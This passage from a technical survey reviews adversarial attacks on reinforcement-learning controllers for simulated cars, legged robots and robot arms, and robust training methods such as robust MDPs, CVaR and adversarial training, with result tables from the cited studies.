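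Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much planning ahead strengthens an attack. They first train a "deceptive" policy to collect as little reward as possible, then alter the victim's observation at every step so that the victim acts as the deceptive policy would. The table gives average rewards for four simulated robots, with the same noise limit across each row. The step-by-step attack in the table changes the victim's action as much as it can at each moment, without looking ahead.

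| Robot | No noise | Random noise | Step-by-step attack | Planned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,861 | 5,528 | 1,648 | −841 |
| Hopper | 3,290 | 2,850 | 1,869 | 112 |
| Walker2d | 4,491 | 4,275 | 902 | −30 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,102 | 5,336 | 1,799 | −315 |

Random noise reduces Walker2d's reward by 5 per cent, the step-by-step attack by 80 per cent, and the planned attack by 100 per cent. Planning makes a bigger difference for Hopper, where the step-by-step attack reduces reward by 43 per cent and the planned attack by 97 per cent.

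The step-by-step attack is weaker partly because it interferes even when the controller's normal action would lead towards the worst outcome. To make a car crash at a junction, for example, an adversary may first have to let it drive there normally.

In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025) used planned attacks on RL driving controllers that had to turn left across oncoming traffic in simulation. Each controller received its own vehicle's speed and heading and the relative positions and velocities of the six nearest vehicles, and the adversary altered these numbers slightly. A controller trained with PPO completed every turn without an attack, but its success rate fell to 41, 3.5 and 1 per cent as the limit on these alterations rose from 0.01 to 0.03 and 0.05. A controller trained with SAC, another RL algorithm, succeeded in 99 per cent of turns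 at the smallest limit but only 6.5 per cent at the largest.

Fan and colleagues examined one run step by step and found that the crashes followed several altered observations whose individual effects seemed minor. A third controller, trained with TD3, barely changed its output when they perturbed single observations, but its success rate fell from 74 to 5 per cent at the largest budget. Testing only single observations would therefore not have revealed the weakness.

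### Opponents that win by falling over

Other drivers can change what a car observes by moving, even though they cannot edit its observations directly. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarial Policies* that an opponent's movements can be enough to make a learned controller fail. The victims were simulated robots that had learned two-player games, including football penalties and sumo wrestling, by self-play. Because the victim's network is fixed, the adversary can treat it as part of the environment and learn to beat it with ordinary RL. The adversary needs to observe the victim's actions but not its weights. It trained for 20 million steps, under 3 per cent as many as the victims.

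In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker to reach a line. A normal blocker stopped the runner in 47 per cent of games. An adversary playing as the blocker stopped the runner in 86 per cent, although it never stood up and instead crumpled to the ground in a contorted position.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner. This "masked" runner lost 78 per cent of games against a normal blocker, up from 47 per cent without the mask, but won 99 per cent against the adversary. The adversary had therefore been winning through what the runner observed, not by getting in its way. Unfamiliar behaviour alone doesn't explain the result, because blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 per cent of games.

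In sumo, where an adversary that falls over loses at once, the method won 88 per cent of matches against one victim but did worse than normal opponents against the other two.

Training the victim further against an adversary protected it only from that adversary. A second search found a new adversary that won by tripping the victim. The victims' original self-play training had not prepared them for either opponent, which fits the weakness of self-play in traffic. However, the games are strictly competitive, whereas few drivers gain from another driver's failure.

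### Making a walking robot fall

At ETH Zurich, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, attacked controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Their adversary is a neural network trained by RL. It observes the robot's state and outputs disturbances, and its parameters $\theta$ maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(-\mathbb{1}_{\text{alive}} + r^{\text{aux}}_t\big)\Big] \;-\; \lambda \prod_i \lVert\theta^i\rVert_\infty .$$

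The term $\mathbb{1}_{\text{alive}}$ is 1 for every step in which the robot has not failed. The adversary is penalized for each such step, so it does best by making the robot fall quickly. The auxiliary reward $r^{\text{aux}}_t$ grows when the body tilts or shakes and when the motors exceed their torque limits, which gives the adversary a signal to learn from before it has caused its first fall.

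The last term makes the disturbances rise and fall gradually. Without it, the adversary learned to flip between the largest positive and negative disturbances, which real sensor errors seldom do. The term penalises, with strength $\lambda$, the product of the weight norms over the layers $i$ of the adversary's network. This product limits how sharply the network's output can change when its input changes slightly.

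Shi and colleagues also kept the disturbances within limits based on field experience. A push of 10,000 N would topple a 50 kg robot, but it would reveal nothing about the controller. For their main attack they allowed:

- commands of up to 0.5 m/s in each horizontal direction and 0.5 rad/s of turning;
- errors of up to 3° in the robot's estimate of its own tilt and heading;
- forces of up to 15 N on each axis at the feet.

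Each disturbance could change by at most a tenth of its maximum in one 0.02-second step. The 3° limit was realistic, since the robot's estimates were sometimes off by almost that much even on a flat indoor floor.

#### A basic controller

Shi and colleagues first attacked a simple walking controller that had no visual input about the ground. They told the simulated robot to walk forwards at 0.4 m/s and let the adversary push its body with up to 100 N along each horizontal axis. The robot fell every time. They also ran four standard push tests within the same force limit: a constant push, random pushes every two seconds, pushes of maximum strength in random directions, and a brief impact. None caused a fall in 1,000 trials. The tests were not perfectly matched, because the adversary could adjust its push at every step.

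One hundred volunteers with a background in robotics then tried to topple the simulated robot with joysticks, which controlled both pushes and some of the robot's commands. Each had five minutes. Three volunteers succeeded, taking between 4.0 and 11.5 seconds on average to bring the robot down. A learned adversary took 1.38 seconds, even though it was limited to five changes a second and had no information about the joints. The adversary had the advantage of a full training run, so the comparison is better evidence about the value of automated search than about human skill.

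#### A field-proven controller

The second target was much tougher and rarely failed in the field. It had walked through tunnels and caves for the team that won the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an American contest for exploration robots. Shi and colleagues attacked it with false tilt and heading estimates and hostile commands. With errors of up to 3°, the robot lost its balance on flat ground, both in simulation and in the laboratory, but it stayed upright in both when the errors were scaled down to 2°.

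The result at 2° is weaker evidence than the one at 3° because Shi and colleagues obtained it by scaling down an existing attack. An adversary trained specifically for the 2° limit might still have made the controller fail.

Within the limits, hostile commands, false estimates and forces on the feet each failed to topple this controller on their own, but any two of them together toppled it. The controller would therefore have passed tests that vary one factor at a time.

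The adversary could also use its surroundings. Near stairs in simulation, it first turned the robot towards the edge and then made it fall.

#### The adversary needs its own definition of failure

A common way to build an adversary is to train it on the negative of the controller's reward. When Shi and colleagues did this, the robot walked badly but did not fall. Walking rewards mostly score how well the robot keeps to the commanded speed, lifts its feet and spares its motors. A fall gives a reward of 0, while bad walking keeps adding penalties, so the adversary can lower the total further by keeping the robot upright. When Shi and colleagues removed the $\mathbb{1}_{\text{alive}}$ term from their own objective, the adversary also caused no falls. Without some of the auxiliary terms, it still succeeded but needed up to three times as much training.

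The reward that Fan and colleagues gave their driving agent shows the same problem. At each step, the reward is the car's speed divided by the maximum speed of 15 m/s, minus 1 if there is a collision. A car that drives at 13 m/s for 15 steps and crashes at the next collects about 12.9, while a car that stands still collects 0. An adversary that minimises this reward would therefore gain more by stopping the car than by crashing it. Fan and colleagues instead reward their adversary only for collisions.

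A controller that withstands a reward-minimising adversary may therefore have withstood only an attack on its comfort or speed, so readers need to know the adversary's objective before trusting the result.

#### Training on the attacks

Shi and colleagues next trained the field-proven controller further in simulation, replacing the usual random disturbances with the learned adversary 5 per cent of the time. They kept the share low because too many attacks make a controller overcautious. New adversaries then failed to topple it, even with orientation errors of up to 5°, and on the real robot it also withstood extra pushes from the operator. The extra training barely affected how accurately it followed speed commands, with the average error changing by less than 0.01 m/s on every terrain they tested.

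A failed attack doesn't prove that no attack exists. An adversary tends to settle on one strategy in each training run, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee to find every weakness. For example, after they trained the basic controller against an adversary that could push towards only one side, a new adversary toppled it by pushing towards the other. In a similar experiment, protecting both sides took two rounds of attack and retraining.

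It took stronger attacks to topple a controller trained with domain randomisation (random pushes of up to 100 N) than one trained without it, but learned pushes within the same limit still succeeded. The same method also toppled a simulated robot whose controller was not learned. That robot used model predictive control, in which a computer repeatedly plans the next movements from equations an engineer wrote.

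#### Later work on legged robots

The ETH adversary falsified the robot's sense of its own orientation but not its perception of the terrain. *Keep on Going* (2025) extends learned attacks to terrain perception and to a humanoid, the Unitree G1, and uses them selectively during training. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares another learned attack with random noise and standard gradient methods on a simulated ANYmal. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) instead searches for terrain that makes a robot fall, and notes that only a few studies have set out to generate failures for legged robots.

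The timing of an attack matters especially for walking robots because their stability changes within each stride. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) explains that a robot has a smaller base of support when fewer of its feet are on the ground, and that a foot that has just landed may slip. A small disturbance at such a moment can destabilize the robot more than a larger one at another time.

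### Printed patches and driving

Attacks that edit a controller's inputs directly require access to its software. A physically realisable attack uses only things someone could place in the world, most often a printed patch with a pattern optimised to mislead the network.

Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested adversarial patches on three complete driving systems in the CARLA simulator. The attacker had the weights of the image network but not the rest of the software. Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three systems. A patch of random noise, tried on only one of the systems, had no effect.

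Steering attacks were much harder. The patches changed the network's proposed path, but the cars stayed in their lanes. Two of the systems had a few lines of hand-written rules that overrode the network when its path pointed too far from the next GPS target. With these rules switched off, the attack forced one car out of its lane, but the other still made its turn, probably because of the low-level controller that converts a path into steering. For one system, the GPS rules alone made steering attacks impossible in at least 30 per cent of the town's locations.

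These results come from two locations in one simulated town. Wong and colleagues also switched off the simulator's lighting effects on the patches, which made the attack easier. A patch optimised without allowing for changes in colour and light failed to stop the car.

Attacks on one component often affect the whole system less than the component itself. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks made more than 70 per cent of detections fail without changing how the complete system drove. Partial effects can still be serious. In *Off the Rails* (2026), the planner DiffusionDrive came too close in time to a collision in 22.8 per cent of cases with a universal patch, compared with 4.9 per cent without it.

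A fixed patch also disappears from view once the car has passed it. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) instead put images on a vehicle driving ahead, which changed them in response to the victim's behaviour. This adversary combines false observations with its own behaviour as another driver. In CARLA, they led the victim to a destination they chose on 34 of 39 routes, and they demonstrated the attack on a small physical car. They report high success against TCP, one of the systems whose GPS rules had blocked Wong and colleagues' steering patches. The two studies used different routes and attacks, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that rules that stop a brief, fixed disturbance may not stop one that persists and adapts.

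### Printed patches and robot arms

Robot arms run by VLA models have failed in physical trials too. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) placed a printed 18 cm square patch in view of a real arm controlled by OpenVLA. The arm's success rate fell from 72 to 12 per cent on one task and from 58 to 8 per cent on another, with 50 trials per condition. The attacker had some access to the model's internal signals but used only the opening moments of a task to design the patch. In simulation, patches designed from the first 30 camera frames caused failure in 81 per cent of runs, and those designed from the first ten did so in 59 per cent. Blurring or compressing the images still left the failure rate at about 80 per cent.

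Wang and colleagues did not test an ordinary printed sheet on the real arm, so some of the loss may come from having any unfamiliar object in view. Two studies in simulation, *Hidden in Plain Sight* and *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), did make that comparison. Liu, Lin and colleagues optimised a 25 cm patch against FastWAM, a model that combines action with prediction of the scene, and used it unchanged on other models, including LaWAM. The table gives success rates in per cent.

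| Model and attacker's knowledge | No patch | Ordinary or random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, no access to weights | 76.5 | 60.5 | 20.7 |
| FastWAM, full access | 95.5 | 62.3 | 35.3 |
| LaWAM, no access | 99.0 | 92.3 | 41.8 |

A random pattern alone causes more than half of FastWAM's loss, so much of that loss is ordinary sensitivity to an unfamiliar scene. The random pattern barely affects LaWAM, but LaWAM loses 57 points to a patch designed for a different model. A robot can therefore pass a test with random clutter and still be vulnerable to an attacker who has never had access to its network.

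## How is worst-case performance made a training objective, and does it help?

A controller trained to maximize average reward gains little from preparing for rare events, which are the events an adversary looks for. Designers can instead include worst-case performance in the training objective. These methods differ in what they assume about probabilities and in how cautious they make the controller.

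### The price of a rare crash

The car in the braking example can start braking 40 m or 60 m before the obstacle. Suppose braking at 40 m carries a penalty of 1,000 if the road is wet, because the car crashes, and no penalty if the road is dry. Braking at 60 m always carries a penalty of 10 for lost time. The designer estimates a 0.5 per cent chance that the road is wet.

| Objective | Cost of braking at 40 m | Cost of braking at 60 m | Better choice |
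|---|---|---|---|
| Average, with a 0.5% chance of a wet road | 5 | 10 | 40 m |
| Worst average, if that chance may be as high as 2% | 20 | 10 | 60 m |
| Average over the worst 5% of outcomes | 100 | 10 | 60 m |

The ordinary average favours 60 m only once the chance of a wet road exceeds 1 per cent, so 40 m is the right choice only if the true chance is no more than twice the designer's estimate of 0.5 per cent. A designer who doubts the estimate can compare the two braking points at the least favourable chance in a plausible range. The average over the worst 5 per cent of outcomes still uses the 0.5 per cent estimate but leaves out most of the uneventful stops. A tenth of the outcomes it includes are crashes, which gives the cost of 100.

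### Planning for the worst model

A robust Markov decision process replaces the single set of transition probabilities with a set $U$ of possible models, and the best controller is the one with the highest worst-case value:

$$\max_\pi \min_{P \in U} V_P(\pi).$$

Chi and colleagues define $U$ as every model within a distance $\sigma$ of a nominal model $P^0$, the designer's best estimate. If they measure distance by total variation, $\sigma$ is the most probability that an imaginary opponent can move from some outcomes to others. For the braking car, if the nominal chance of a wet road is 0.5 per cent and $\sigma = 0.015$, the opponent can raise that chance to 2 per cent.

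To find the best policy in an ordinary process, algorithms use the Bellman equation, which breaks a long plan into single steps. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. It equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states. The robust version adds a minimum:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{P \in U_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} P(s') \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

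Here $U_{s,a}$ contains the possible distributions of the next state after action $a$ in state $s$. With total variation, the opponent does the most harm by moving probability $\sigma$ from the best next states to the worst one.

Robust value iteration solves the equation by starting with $Q = 0$ everywhere and repeatedly replacing each $Q(s,a)$ with the right-hand side. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, about 460 passes are enough to reduce the error to 1 per cent of its initial size.

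Planning for the worst model doesn't necessarily take more data. Chi and colleagues compare how many simulated transitions it takes to find a nearly optimal policy when all states and actions can be listed. When total variation measures the distance between models, the robust problem takes no more transitions than the ordinary one, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. If the uncertainty radius $\sigma$ is larger than $1-\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, it takes fewer by a factor of about $\sigma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 for $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\sigma = 0.1$. With the $\chi^2$ divergence, the robust problem can take many more. These results do not automatically extend to neural network controllers for driving or walking.

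### Why the opponent gets a fresh choice everywhere

In the robust Bellman equation, the opponent can choose a different model for every state and action. Researchers call an uncertainty set rectangular if it allows these choices to be made independently. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains how rectangularity allows the usual step-by-step algorithms to work, and interprets the problem as a game against an opponent who picks the transitions.

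Real uncertainty is often linked across states, since a road that is wet at one bend is usually wet at the next. Uncertainty sets that allow such links are called non-rectangular, and *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out that the error-shrinking Bellman updates do not exist for them. *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) states that the general problem is strongly NP-hard, even for convex sets, so no efficient method can solve every case unless P equals NP.

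Designers therefore often replace a linked set with a larger, separated (rectangular) one, which can make the controller too cautious. For example, a loaded truck may slide on slippery ground and tip over on ground with too much grip. Suppose it incurs a penalty of 100 if the ground is slippery at a braking point, another 100 if grip is high in the next bend, and no other penalties. If the grip is the same throughout the trip, the worst total is 100. The rectangular set also allows slippery ground at the braking point and high grip in the bend, for a total of 200. A planner using that set would choose a detour with a fixed penalty of 150, although no real trip on the direct route can incur more than 100.

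Some linked sets avoid this problem. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) studies "r-rectangular" sets, in which a few uncertain factors shape the transitions from many states. A policy has the same worst-case value over the separated extension of such a set as over the set itself, so the extension adds no caution. The truck's grip doesn't fit this pattern, because the harmful level of grip changes from one place to the next.

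### When only the observation is false

In a state-adversarial Markov decision process, the opponent leaves the road and the car alone and changes only what the controller observes. For a fixed controller, the worst-case value satisfies

$$V(s) = \min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} \sum_a \pi(a \mid s+\delta)\Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big].$$

The false observation $s+\delta$ appears only inside the policy $\pi$. Rewards and transitions still depend on the true state $s$.

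A new difficulty here is that several true states can produce the same observation. For example, the car whose distance sensor can be wrong by up to 7 m needs 33.3 m to stop on a dry road, so it must brake as soon as the sensor reads 40.3 m in case the adversary is overstating the gap by 7 m. If the adversary is instead understating the gap by 7 m, the car brakes at a true distance of 47.3 m and stops 14 m too early. A rule based on that reading alone cannot prevent both a crash in the first case and an early stop in the second.

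### Averaging over the bad outcomes

The average over the worst outcomes is the conditional value at risk (CVaR). For a cost $C$ and a fraction $\alpha$ of worst outcomes,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_\eta \Big\{ \eta + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\eta,\, 0)\big] \Big\}.$$

The best $\eta$ is the threshold at which the worst outcomes begin. For braking at 40 m with $\alpha = 0.05$, that threshold is 0, and the formula gives $5/0.05 = 100$. CVaR equals the average cost when $\alpha = 1$ and approaches the worst possible cost as $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero.

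CVaR protects against unlucky outcomes, assuming the probabilities are right, while a robust process protects against errors in the probabilities. The two are closely related mathematically, because the average cost over the worst 5 per cent of outcomes equals the highest average cost an opponent could cause by multiplying the probability of any outcome by up to 20. In the braking example, the opponent raises the chance of a wet road from 0.5 to 10 per cent, and the average cost is again 100.

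Estimating CVaR from random runs is difficult when bad outcomes are rare. A batch of 200 simulated stops contains no wet roads 37 per cent of the time. In such a batch, braking at 40 m appears to carry no penalty, even when measured by CVaR. An adversary avoids this problem by searching for the bad cases directly.

### Training as a game

A driving network has too many possible observations to list in a table, so researchers usually train a second network to approximate the opponent. If $J$ is the controller's average reward, $\theta$ its parameters and $\psi$ those of the adversary, the problem becomes

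$$\max_\theta \min_\psi J(\pi_\theta, \nu_\psi),$$

where $\nu_\psi$ is the adversary's policy. This is adversarial training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, note that a game of this kind with finitely many states and actions has an equilibrium, at which neither player can gain by changing its policy. They also cite earlier work in which training was unstable even for simple linear systems, so alternating updates of two networks may never reach such a point.

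An adversary can also be too strong for the controller to learn from. *From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) considers adversaries that control other vehicles and often create collisions no driver could avoid. The controller then receives a large penalty whatever it does, so the penalty doesn't show which action was better and pushes the controller towards excessive caution. An obstacle placed 10 m ahead of a car travelling at 20 m/s would have the same effect.

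Mei and colleagues therefore require that at least one policy can handle every scenario $\phi'$ the adversary generates:

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi, \phi') \ge \delta_{\text{safe}},$$

where $\delta_{\text{safe}}$ is a minimum acceptable reward. Nobody can check all policies, so they use a rule-based expert driver to build examples of preferred scenarios and fine-tune the generator on those. They also predict which scenarios the current controller will find difficult and practise on those more often. The full method needed up to 40.6 per cent fewer training steps than the baselines. However, the expert's own limits affect the training, because a scenario that defeats the expert might still be solvable by a better driver.

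### Left turns under constant attack

Fan and colleagues also used their planned attacks on cars turning left across traffic in a training method, IGCARL (October 2025). The driver trains while the adversary alters the driver's observations at every step.

Two constraints keep the driver from adapting to the attacks at the expense of normal driving. On true observations, its actions must have a low collision risk, as estimated by the adversary's value network. Its actions on true and altered observations, $o$ and $o'$, must also stay close, with $\mathbb{E}\lVert\pi(o)-\pi(o')\rVert^2 \le 0.01$. Training penalizes violations of either constraint, and the penalty grows for as long as a violation continues.

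The table shows collision rates in per cent over 200 turns per test, at three perturbation budgets $\epsilon$. SAC_Lag and FNI were trained with safety constraints but no attacks, and DARRL was trained against attacks computed one step at a time.

| Controller | No attack | $\epsilon = 0.01$ | $\epsilon = 0.03$ | $\epsilon = 0.05$ | Speed without attack (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.0 | 58.7 | 96.5 | 99.0 | 13.05 |
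| SAC | 0.0 | 0.6 | 64.6 | 93.5 | 13.11 |
| SAC_Lag | 0.0 | 1.4 | 83.3 | 92.3 | 13.12 |
| FNI | 0.0 | 9.6 | 49.8 | 93.0 | 12.76 |
| DARRL | 1.5 | 2.5 | 42.8 | 31.8 | 12.78 |
| IGCARL | 0.0 | 4.0 | 25.5 | 12.8 | 12.57 |

Safety constraints alone gave little protection at the largest budget. Training on one-step attacks helped DARRL considerably, but it still crashed in almost a third of turns. The TD3 controller, whose output hardly changed when Fan and colleagues perturbed single observations, crashed in 76.5 per cent of turns. Its training had not aimed for this stability, but its crashes suggest that IGCARL's second constraint would not be enough without training against planned attacks.

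Fan and colleagues report that IGCARL's success rate is at least 27.9 per cent higher than that of the best existing methods. This is a relative gain, and the absolute gain at the largest budget is 19 percentage points. At the smallest budget, IGCARL crashed more often than SAC, SAC_Lag and DARRL.

IGCARL also crashed half as often at $\epsilon = 0.05$ as at 0.03. An adversary with the larger budget can use every attack available under the smaller one, so its strongest attack on the same controller must be at least as harmful. Either the controllers in the two columns were trained separately, or the adversary at 0.05 missed attacks that would have worked.

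In ordinary driving, without an attack, IGCARL had no collisions and was only about 4 per cent slower than the fastest controller. It also still outperformed DARRL under attack in lighter and heavier traffic. For random noise and one-step attacks, Fan and colleagues measured how much the chosen acceleration changed, but not how often the car crashed. The small changes are encouraging, but they do not prove that the driving was safe, as TD3's failure showed.

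### Five attacks per turn

A false observation matters most at a few moments, such as when the car decides whether to enter a gap in traffic. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, therefore allow their adversary to alter at most five of the 30 decisions in a left turn. Their training method, CARRL, works as follows:

1. At each step, the adversary receives the true observation $o$, the acceleration the driver intends to choose and the number of attacks left. It decides whether to attack and, if so, which acceleration $u$ the driver should choose instead.
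2. If it attacks, the program searches for a false observation that produces $u$. It starts from $\delta = 0$ and repeats the following update 50 times, where "clip" keeps every entry of $\delta$ between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\Big(\delta - \tfrac{\epsilon}{50}\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_\delta \big(u - \pi(o+\delta)\big)^2\Big).$$

3. The driver acts on $o+\delta$, or on $o$ if there is no attack. It earns reward for speed and loses 1 for a collision. The adversary earns 1 for a collision and nothing otherwise.
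4. In the driver's training phase, the program stores attacked and normal steps in separate memories and updates the driver on batches drawn half from each. It adds a penalty if the attacks change the driver's choices too much.
5. In the adversary's training phase, the program updates the adversary so that its attacks cause more collisions.
6. The two phases alternate for a fixed number of rounds.

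The separate memories matter because the adversary can attack at most five times in 30 steps, so random batches from a single memory would contain few attacked decisions. Giving the adversary a count of its remaining attacks also solves a theoretical problem. The limit covers the whole run, so whether to attack now depends on how many attacks came before. With the count included in the state, the adversary can make each decision from the current state alone.

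Wei and colleagues tested the controllers on 500 turns for each training seed. The table again gives collision rates in per cent.

| Controller | No attack | $\epsilon = 0.03$ | $\epsilon = 0.05$ | $\epsilon = 0.07$ | Speed without attack (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.0 | 82.2 | 87.3 | 90.0 | 12.97 |
| SAC_Lag | 3.7 | 31.8 | 50.5 | 61.3 | 12.68 |
| DARRL | 18.3 | 51.8 | 57.8 | 65.2 | 12.73 |
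| CARRL | 0.0 | 3.7 | 4.4 | 38.7 | 10.98 |

The PPO row supports the idea that a few moments matter most. At $\epsilon = 0.03$, five attacks made PPO crash in 82 per cent of turns, not far below the 96.5 per cent that Fan and colleagues measured with attacks at every step.

CARRL greatly reduces the damage at the two smaller budgets, but its collision rate rises almost ninefold between 0.05 and 0.07. It also drives 15 per cent slower than PPO without an attack. Lower speed may explain part of its robustness, but probably not all, because CARRL crashed less often than SAC_Lag at the largest budget (in 38.7 per cent of turns, compared with 61.3) although their average speeds were similar (11.28 and 11.42 m/s).

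Wei and colleagues tested whether the protection carries over to attacks without the five-attack limit by comparing CARRL with a variant trained against attacks at every step. CARRL's collision rate was 26.83 per cent lower, but its success rate was 6.5 per cent lower, so more of its runs must have ended without a crash or a completed turn. CARRL did clearly better than the variant without attacks and under the limited attack, which Wei and colleagues attribute to the variant's lack of practice with true observations.

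It is unclear whether CARRL improves on IGCARL, because Wei and colleagues did not use IGCARL as a baseline, even though the two teams overlap. Readers also cannot compare the two papers' results directly, because DARRL's crash rate without attacks was 1.5 per cent of turns in one study and 18.3 per cent in the other, on what is nominally the same task.

Neither study reports training a new adversary against the finished controller. This is a serious gap, because adversarial training may protect a controller only from the adversary used in training, as Gleave and colleagues found in two-player games. Shi and colleagues did run this test on their retrained walking robot.

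### An adversary that holds back

Wu and colleagues address the problem of overly strong adversaries in simulated walking, hopping, running and pole-balancing tasks. In their method, RACER (September 2026), the adversary's reward is

$$r_a = -\big(r_p + R(s)\big),$$

where $r_p$ is the controller's reward and $R(s)$ measures how close the robot is to failing, for example how far its torso has dropped below a threshold. The adversary loses reward when the robot is already in trouble, so it learns to ease off and the robot gets to practise recovering. Wu and colleagues call the method risk-sensitive, but it does not use CVaR.

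When a two-legged robot was trained to run, weakening the adversary's attack in risky states gave much better results than strengthening it there. An adversary for training may therefore need a different reward from one for testing, because the test adversary should push a robot that is already stumbling.

RACER also stabilises the value estimates. SAC, the underlying algorithm, estimates the value of each action with two networks and uses the lower estimate. Attacks make the two estimates diverge, so the lower one becomes too pessimistic. RACER penalises large differences between them.

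Wu and colleagues did test against new adversaries, freezing each finished controller and training an adversary specifically to defeat it. RACER averaged 300 on the running task, compared with 258 for RARL, the standard method of adversarial training. The scores were 190 and 153 on the hopping task, and 310 and 268 for a simulated cheetah. But RACER's standard deviation across the five training seeds was about 47 for running and 191 for hopping, so these leads are uncertain.

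On all four tasks, RACER under attack scored at least as well as ordinary SAC without an attack, which suggests that RACER's training did little harm to its ordinary performance. The comparison doesn't show how much adversarial training helps, because SAC faced no adversary in this test.

The adversaries may also have been fairly weak. In the pole-balancing task, QARL, an earlier method, scored 498 against a new adversary but averaged 295 when Wu and colleagues removed the adversary and varied the physical properties of the system. A controller's success against an adversary is therefore weak evidence that it can handle changes in the machine itself. RACER did better than the other methods in these physical tests too.

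### Random noise or a worst case?

Randomisation is the simpler alternative. There is no second network to train and no game that might become unstable.

Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, compared the two approaches for disturbances to the motor commands of simulated robots. Their own method puts the worst disturbance directly into the Bellman equation:

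$$Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\, Q_{\text{adv}}(s', a'+\delta)\Big].$$

One network learns $Q_{\text{adv}}$ and another learns the ordinary value, and the controller maximises a weighted mix of the two. No separate adversary has to learn a policy. When maximising the two values would change the controller in conflicting ways, the algorithm removes the conflicting part of each change.

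The table shows average reward, first without disturbances and then under the strongest attack. For that attack, Nie and colleagues trained a new value network for each finished controller and used it to choose the most harmful disturbances. All the controllers use the TD3 algorithm or a variant of it. Commands range from −1 to 1, and robust training limited disturbances to 0.15 for Ant and 0.2 for the others.

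| Robot | Ordinary training | Random noise | Adversary trained alongside | Nie and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,548 / 719 | 5,330 / 2,130 | 705 / 56 | 6,228 / 2,853 |
| Walker2d | 3,953 / 740 | 3,830 / 1,064 | 2,616 / 1,070 | 4,725 / 1,172 |
| Hopper | 3,155 / 621 | 2,887 / 778 | 2,865 / 806 | 3,618 / 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,745 / 2,941 | 11,167 / 2,902 | 1,461 / 676 | 12,088 / 3,228 |

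Training with random noise compares well with training against an adversary that learns alongside the controller. Noise reduced ordinary reward by at most 8 per cent, while the adversary reduced it by 85 per cent or more on Ant and HalfCheetah. Even under the strongest attack, controllers trained with noise did far better on those two robots and about equally well on the others. Training against a poorly balanced adversary can evidently make a controller perform badly with or without an attack.

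Nie and colleagues' method had the highest averages in every column, including those without disturbances, so worst-case training does not always reduce ordinary performance. This may be because the ordinary controllers had not reached the best achievable reward, which left room for a different training method to improve results both with and without disturbances. The method was still far from robust, losing 54 to 75 per cent of its reward under the strongest attack. On Walker2d, its lead over training with random noise was well within the margin of error under attack. Training on that robot also took 5.4 hours, compared with 1.9 hours for ordinary training. The main tests disturbed only the commands, so they give no evidence about false observations or altered friction.

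Training with random noise does not reliably protect a controller either. When Nie and colleagues repeated the experiment with PPO, training with noise lowered Walker2d's reward under the strongest attack from 1,319 to 899, while their own method raised it to 1,936. If an attack needs 20 successive errors to follow a particular pattern of signs, random noise will produce it about once in a million attempts. A controller may therefore finish training without encountering such an attack, which helps to explain why learned pushes toppled a walking robot that had trained with random pushes of the same size.

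Randomisation is usually the better starting point for wet roads, heavy loads and worn motors, where no opponent coordinates the disturbances. Designers can make the controller more cautious by sampling dangerous conditions more often than they occur. In the braking example, braking at 60 m scores better on the ordinary average if more than 1 per cent of training stops are on wet roads.

Worst-case training is easier to justify when disturbances can build up over several steps and a failure would have severe consequences. The results from CARRL and the retrained walking robot suggest using the adversary sparingly, so that the controller still gets plenty of practice in normal conditions.

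## How are safety and traffic rules turned into a measurable specification?

Adversarial training makes a controller better at earning its reward under attack, which helps only if the reward measures good driving. Most driving rewards are weighted sums of terms for progress, comfort and safety.

These weights let the controller trade a violation for a large enough gain elsewhere. Suppose a reward gives 1 point for every second saved and subtracts 50 for running a red light. If a light will stay red for 60 seconds, the controller gains a net 10 points by running it. Raising the penalty to 100 prevents this at that light, but not at one that will stay red for two minutes. Whether the car stops therefore depends on how long the light stays red as well as on the two weights.

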